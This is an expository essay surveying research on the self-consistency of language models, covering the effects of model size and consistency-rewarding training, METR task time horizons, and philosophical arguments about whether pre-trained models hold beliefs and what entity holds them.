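In an older test, Ward and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and its post-trained version had the same accuracy and the same coherence score, which measures how well a model's answers fit together. The questions came from a collection called Leap-of-Thought and were grouped in threes, such as whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that answers "yes" to the first two should also answer "yes" to the third.

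This result comes from one pair of models on easy questions, and a model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect coherence score. Still, it fits the rest of the evidence. Post-training changes how much a misleading context affects an answer, but it doesn't necessarily change how well the model's usual answers fit together.

### Larger models

Larger models needed less coherence boosting, and their answers also tend to be more consistent between threads. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six post-trained Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on reworded questions. The larger ones were more accurate and changed their answers less often. Reasoning before answering also helped, but the models still often changed their answers when a question was reworded.

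*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) reported a similar trend in OpenAI's models, using number sequences with several valid continuations. For example, 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the gaps grow by one. The models gave the next number in one context and the rule in another, and the more capable models gave matching answers more often. Those models differed in their training as well as their size.

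Knowledge could explain much of this trend, since larger models give more correct answers and correct answers are consistent with each other. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, removed that advantage by writing multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. They checked whether a model's belief changed as the context grew. Size alone did not improve consistency on this test.

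Further pre-training on code and mathematics did improve it. This training is still text prediction, like the long-document training that kept improving models' use of distant text. Together, these results are good evidence that the limit depends on what a model learns to predict, not on text prediction as such. Code and mathematics plausibly help because later lines of a program or proof often depend exactly on an earlier definition, so keeping track of that definition reduces prediction loss far more than keeping track of Mary's diet.

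However, the same models also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues infer that consistent beliefs and surface consistency are not necessarily linked. A model can keep its choice as the text grows and still draw faulty conclusions from it.

Size also changes how context influences a model. In Liu and Chu's opinion test, including a sentence in the prompt raised that sentence's log probability per token by 3.91 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.35 for the largest. The included sentence's effect on a different sentence that answered the question grew from 0.06 to 0.27. Larger models copied a little less and responded more to the topic or style of the prompt. In Du and colleagues' test, larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models were less likely to accept false statements, while the post-trained Qwen3 models accepted them at a high rate at nearly every size.

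There is less evidence on how size affects long-range coherence, and it is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the coherence of post-trained models' texts out of 10.

| Model | Asked for 1,024 words | Asked for 8,192 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.20 | 6.25 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.35 | 7.35 | −1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.20 | 8.45 | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.50 | 8.25 | −1.25 |

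The larger Llama lost less coherence than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen lost more than the smaller Qwen. The ratings cover structure and logical connections in general, so they may miss a single contradiction between distant pages. Many of the texts were also much shorter than the prompt requested.

### Training that rewards consistency

A reward for a single reply can depend on whether the reply fits the earlier text in its thread, but it doesn't compare separate threads. Reinforcement learning with such a reward can therefore improve consistency within a thread, while agreement between threads seems to need relational objectives that compare them.

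In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had post-trained models play three kinds of character: a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient with a condition such as depression. Another model judged whether each line fitted the character's description. By this measure, 62% of Llama 3.1 8B's lines fitted when it played the chat partner, 82% when it played the student and 66% when it played the patient.

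The judge found 99% of the chat partner's lines compatible with everything the character had said earlier, so the character was consistent with itself but had drifted from the description at the start of the context. Post-training can cause inconsistency as well as reduce it. Simulated patients tended to recover suddenly after a few turns, and Abdulhai and colleagues point out that post-training often makes models helpful and cheerful, which conflicts with playing someone who is depressed.

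Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama further, using the judge's verdict on each line as the reward. Relative to the original model, the share of lines that fitted the description rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. It stayed high as conversations grew to 60 turns, the longest tested. People who rated some of the conversations also found an improvement, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to produce lines this particular judge would accept. The training covered only single conversations, leaving consistency across several sessions to future work.

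Besides keeping a stable character, a consistent model should change its answer when the evidence changes. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with puzzles that a program can mark exactly. A model receives a list of possible rules and then a series of clues, and after each clue it lists the rules that are still possible. For example, if the numbers 9, 2, 8 fit the hidden rule, the rule can't be "ascending order". If a later message corrects that clue, "ascending order" may have to go back on the list. A second puzzle uses readings from a faulty electrical circuit.

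Xu and colleagues counted a model as failing a puzzle if it went wrong in any of three attempts. By this strict standard, Qwen2.5-7B, a post-trained model, failed 97–99% of the puzzles. Instructions to keep track of the valid clues helped it somewhat but made the newer Qwen3.5-9B worse on several measures.

The researchers also varied distance. Models failed more often when more redundant clues followed the last useful one, and when a correction came longer after the clue it replaced. The first result could reflect more chances to make an error rather than decay over distance. The correction result is better evidence of an effect of distance because the model has only one chance to get the correction right, although a longer delay can leave it with more clues to recheck.

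Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for the overlap between their list and the correct one. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B failed before and after training on one of the two puzzles.

| Test | Before training | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: keeping a correct list | 99% | 0% | 42% |
| Rules: revising after a correction | 98% | 2% | 74% |
| Circuits: keeping a correct list | 99% | 6% | 0% |
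| Circuits: revising after a correction | 98% | 28% | 0% |

After the training, failures fell by 70.9% on average across models and measures. The models also got better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although the training had included none, and their scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge barely changed. Failures stayed low even at longer distances when the model had trained on the same kind of puzzle. Training did not change the number of parameters, so the earlier failures can't have come from a lack of capacity. However, every clue in these puzzles is explicit and relevant, whereas in a story it is seldom clear which details will matter later.

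Another kind of training targets the probabilities themselves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. A model's own answers contain no new evidence, so they should not shift its probabilities in a predictable direction:

average of the next P(yes) = current P(yes)

Statisticians call this the martingale property. The perfect predictor in the earlier 70/30 example has it. Its first answer settles all the later ones, so its probability of "yes" moves from 0.7 to either 1 or 0, and the average is still 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A model that moved to 0.9 after "yes" and 0.5 after "no" would not have it, because the average would be 0.78 instead of 0.7.

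Kim and colleagues found that real models' probabilities drifted over the first few answers and then settled. Further training with a loss that penalises this drift reduced it substantially without lowering accuracy. The loss compares a model's predictions in different contexts, but only within a single thread.

### Tasks that take people more than a day

Complete AI systems can now finish tasks that seem to require much long-range consistency. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about one hour.

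A system that lost track of everything more than a few pages back could hardly do this. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate, a system with a 50% chance of completing 27 hours of work would have only about a 0.04% chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. That rate includes only the errors the system fails to correct, and it may make many more that it fixes.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because the models have also gone through extensive post-training and work as agents, inside software that lets them run commands and read and write files. An agent can save a decision in a file and look it up later instead of relying on a distant part of its context. ConStory-Bench doesn't isolate pre-training either, because its models were also post-trained, although they wrote without such tools. To measure what pre-training contributes, researchers would have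 to run a pre-trained model and its post-trained version in the same agent software, with enough examples in the prompt for the pre-trained one to attempt the task.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and look up less. An agent may therefore have to keep much less text consistent than the human working time suggests.

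The estimates also depend on the test. When METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and many contradictions in software are easy to find. Suppose an agent defines a function under one name and, twenty files later, calls it by another. Running the program produces an error message, which puts the conflict into the most recent part of the agent's context. The agent can then fix it using nearby text alone. A model writing a story gets no error message when Mary orders a cheeseburger, so it has to use the distant fact about her without a reminder.

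## What this implies about whether pre-trained models have beliefs

Pre-trained models contradict themselves within paragraphs, across stories and between threads. These contradictions show inconsistent beliefs only if the models have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that they generally don't, and that norms of consistency therefore don't apply to them. Their argument is about what a model's internal states are for, so it doesn't depend on how often the model contradicts itself.

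### The argument from truth

Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but they argue that this is not enough for belief:

1. A false belief is defective simply because it is false. Other representations don't have this standard. Someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake, but someone who wrongly believes it does.
2. The internal states of a pre-trained model have one job, which is to help predict the training text. They are defective if they lead to the wrong probabilities for the next token.
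3. Truth is therefore not their standard of correctness, so they are not beliefs.
4. The training text contradicts itself. A model that captures it well may have to reproduce the contradictions, so a demand for coherence would conflict with the model's only task.
5. Norms of coherence, such as not believing both a statement and its negation, therefore don't apply to the model.

This would be true even if the model contained a detailed picture of the world. If a simple but partly false picture predicted the text best, its false parts would not be flaws.

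People also learn from sources that contradict each other, but Hofweber and colleagues point out that this evidence is still about a single world that contains no contradictions.

### Arational or irrational

Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if norms of rationality don't apply to it, and irrational if they apply and it fails to meet them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational, and so is a pre-trained model.

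Suppose a pre-trained model writes in one thread that Vikings reached North America before Columbus, and in another that Columbus got there first. If the training text contains both claims, each can be a good continuation of its own thread, so the disagreement is not a defect. But few authors introduce a strict vegetarian and then have her order a cheeseburger without comment, so a model that often contradicts itself like this within a thread is bad at predicting text, the task it was trained for, though this does not make it irrational.

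If raters reward truthful answers during post-training, the model's internal states can acquire a new function, that of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that these states may then be beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the norm of coherence now applies. The same weights produce both threads, so if the beliefs belong to the model, it holds the two claims about Columbus at the same time, which is a defect.

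It is still hard to tell whether a post-trained model is irrational, because it has also learned to predict inconsistent text. When it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be coherent or succeeding at matching that text. The inconsistent answers that Salla and colleagues found in post-trained models therefore don't directly measure irrationality. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating the two causes by pre-training models on partly artificial text whose consistency they control. They report that in a companion study of this kind, the models' probabilities seemed to track how inconsistent the text was.

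### Problems with the premises

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can only reward what they believe to be true, so post-training may connect a model to human opinion rather than to the truth. Much of the pre-training text also comes from people trying to write what is true, so the two kinds of training differ less sharply than the argument requires. The researchers reply that human perception raises a similar puzzle, since it shows people how things appear, but they leave the question open.

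They also allow that a model could acquire beliefs in pre-training if its developers chose the text because it was true, but not if the text just happened to be true. Two developers could therefore train on the same documents and end up with identical weights, even though one chose the documents for truth and the other for style. Oddly, only the first developer's model would have beliefs, and no test of either model could reveal the difference.

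Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to a related argument, that a model can't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains, and a model might also track the truth as a means of predicting text.

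This doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a pre-trained model's states may be accurate and deny only that the states' purpose is to be accurate. But the comparison with evolution is a problem for their view too. If human beliefs can have truth as their standard because tracking the truth helped our ancestors reproduce, a model's states could have the same standard because tracking the truth reduced its prediction loss.

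### Strength of belief in two threads

People believe some things more strongly than others, and philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a proposition *p* by its response to "Is it the case that *p*?" Let *A* be the total probability of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "sure", and *D* the total probability of all the ways of dissenting. Then

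credence(p) = A / (A + D)

The formula leaves out every other response, such as a refusal or, from a pre-trained model, another question. It measures only the belief that the model's answers reveal, so it wouldn't work for a model that lies.

The definition includes no text before the question, but it extends easily to a question that comes partway through a thread. Let *p* be the claim that Vikings reached North America before Columbus, and suppose a model gives these probabilities:

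| Thread | Assent | Dissent | Anything else | Credence in *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| The question after a passage from an old schoolbook that calls Columbus the first | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The credence falls from 0.80 in the first thread to 0.25 in the second, although the weights are the same. One could treat 0.80 as the model's real credence, as the original definition does, but that figure comes from an empty context, which is still a context and a rather unusual one. Or one could say that each thread has its own credence, but then the beliefs no longer belong to the model alone.

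Opposite answers don't always mean different credences, because two threads with the same credence can still disagree by chance.

Credences also have their own norm of coherence, which is that the credences in *p* and in its negation should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues defend it with a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A model with a credence of 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in its negation scores 0.45 if *p* is true and 0.65 if *p* is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405 and 0.605, which is more accurate in both cases. A model that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. A pre-trained model has no such aim, and sufficiently inconsistent training text could lead it to give both *p* and its negation a credence above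 one half.

### Standards that come in degrees

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model has internal representations that do the work of beliefs. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answers.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
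- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to write. For example, if researchers edit the model's activations so that "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false, its advice about rainy days should get worse.

No standard is enough by itself. A representation of what is true in some imaginary world could be perfectly coherent without being a belief about the real one. High accuracy on one set of statements can also be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that another team had trained to detect whether a model believed a statement. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40–60% accurate once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

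These standards apply in the same way to pre-trained and post-trained models. Ward and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and its post-trained version were equally coherent, so the two did equally well on one part of one standard. According to Hofweber and colleagues' account, the two could still differ in kind, because only the post-trained version had training that might reward truth.

The standards apply to beliefs at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that it may also be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation, but they leave the question open. Across separate conversations, a model that answers the same question differently when it is reworded may fail the coherence standard, unless only its output changes and its internal representation stays the same.

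### Coherence from a model's own writing

Betz and Richardson (2023) argue in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* that suitably trained language models can be epistemic agents, which hold degrees of belief and revise them rationally. They used the same kind of small models and artificial rankings as in their work on judgment aggregation. For each of 60 models, they simulated 15 authors who shared a ranking of 5–75% of the items. Every text was consistent, but the authors could disagree about the remaining items.

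Pre-training on these texts did not produce coherent beliefs. The models' probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 1, but their probabilities depended on the order of the statements in the context, which should make no difference. Some models also violated more than 15% of the transitivity constraints.

As in the earlier study, the models became more coherent when they trained on their own output. Betz and Richardson then introduced a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that continued this self-training came to accept the new statement and adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. When the models instead trained on the new statement and a fixed record of their old beliefs, measures of transitivity violations more than quadrupled.

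The study shows that a model can become more coherent through self-training, which is only more text prediction and does not reward truth. But it is not evidence that pre-training alone produces coherent beliefs, even when every training document is consistent. Betz and Richardson count the result as belief because the models' probabilities behave largely as beliefs should. Hofweber and colleagues could accept all the measurements and still deny that the states are beliefs. A coherent ranking may be entirely wrong, and self-training would not correct it.

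### Beliefs of a simulated author

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) ascribes beliefs to whole models in a "maximally bland" sense, partly because this helps researchers find and correct errors. Andreas rejects this approach. The people who wrote the training text had incompatible beliefs, so he sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition. He ascribes beliefs only to the individual agents that the model represents in a particular context.

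Andreas claims that a model predicting text sometimes infers part of what the text's author believes and wants, and that these inferences then shape what it writes, much as a person's beliefs and goals shape what they write. Suppose a text begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it well, a model has to infer what else a person with this odd belief would think.

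Some of his evidence comes from a purely pre-trained model. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network indicated with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the model wrote positive or negative reviews. The model had learned to represent a reviewer's attitude, though this is simpler than a set of beliefs about the world.

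On this view, the model simulates two authors in the two threads about Columbus, who disagree with each other but are each consistent. It also changes what the credence formula measures. A credence of 0.80 in a fresh thread could mean that the model simulates an author who is 80% sure. It could also mean that 80% of the possible authors are certain the claim is true and the rest are certain it is false, so no author has a credence of 0.80.

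Long texts are a problem for this view. If the influence of earlier text fades with distance, the author on page ten may not share the beliefs of the author on page one, and a single thread may contain several authors in succession.

### Who or what holds the beliefs

Philosophers have recently proposed several other holders of beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to conversation threads. He says these entities have "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the view that characters are real. These characters exist within a conversation and may depend on a user and more than one model.

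Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider three candidates for what a mind in a language model might be. The first is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The other two depend on personas, which are stable characters that a model can return to, such as the helpful assistant. The second candidate is one persona within one conversation, and the third is the mechanisms that produce that persona wherever it appears.

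The choice of holder determines whether threads that disagree contradict each other:

| Holder of the beliefs | Opposite answers in two threads |
|---|---|
| The model | One holder contradicts itself |
| The model in one conversation | Two holders disagree |
| A persona in one conversation | Two holders disagree |
| A persona wherever it appears | One holder contradicts itself, if the same persona gives both answers |

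Beckmann and Butlin respond to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. They reply that attention carries much more from step to step. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 tokens can draw on 64,000 separate connections to those tokens. These connections don't exist between conversations, so the reply supports a holder of beliefs that lasts for one conversation but not one that spans several.

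They also tested whether a persona persists in this way. A long conversation had led Qwen3 32B, a post-trained model, to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They edited the stored activations for its earlier replies but left the text unchanged. The model gave that description in all ten trials without the edit and called itself a language model in all ten trials with it.

### Playing Darwin

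If beliefs belonged entirely to the simulated character, a model playing Charles Darwin should internally represent Darwin's false beliefs as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with post-trained models playing 15 historical characters. It used probes that separate true statements from false ones, with scores scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1.

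After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B gave the character's identity 98% of the time when asked who it was. But scores rose by only 0.05 for false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether carries light. When challenged, the model defended such claims just 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time.

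*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li et al., 2026) reports much larger shifts in Gemma 3 27B, which is also post-trained. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, its accuracy on questions about that topic had fallen from 86% to 36%, and its internal representation of which answers were factual had reversed. Accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. When the researchers replayed a script in which two models argued about whether they were conscious, the representation flipped back and forth with the speaker. They interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model believes.

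The two studies used different models, characters and probes, so it is unclear why their results differ. Both research teams caution that a probe may detect something other than belief, such as how well a statement fits the context. But in both studies, some representations of fact stayed largely the same when the role changed, which counts against the view that every belief belongs to the character.

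These stable representations may still belong to a character. Post-training gives a model a default persona, the assistant, and what stays stable while the model plays Darwin may be the assistant's view of the facts. A pre-trained model has no default persona, so repeating the Darwin experiment on one would test whether the stable representations of fact come from pre-training. The prompt would be the opening of a document instead of instructions.
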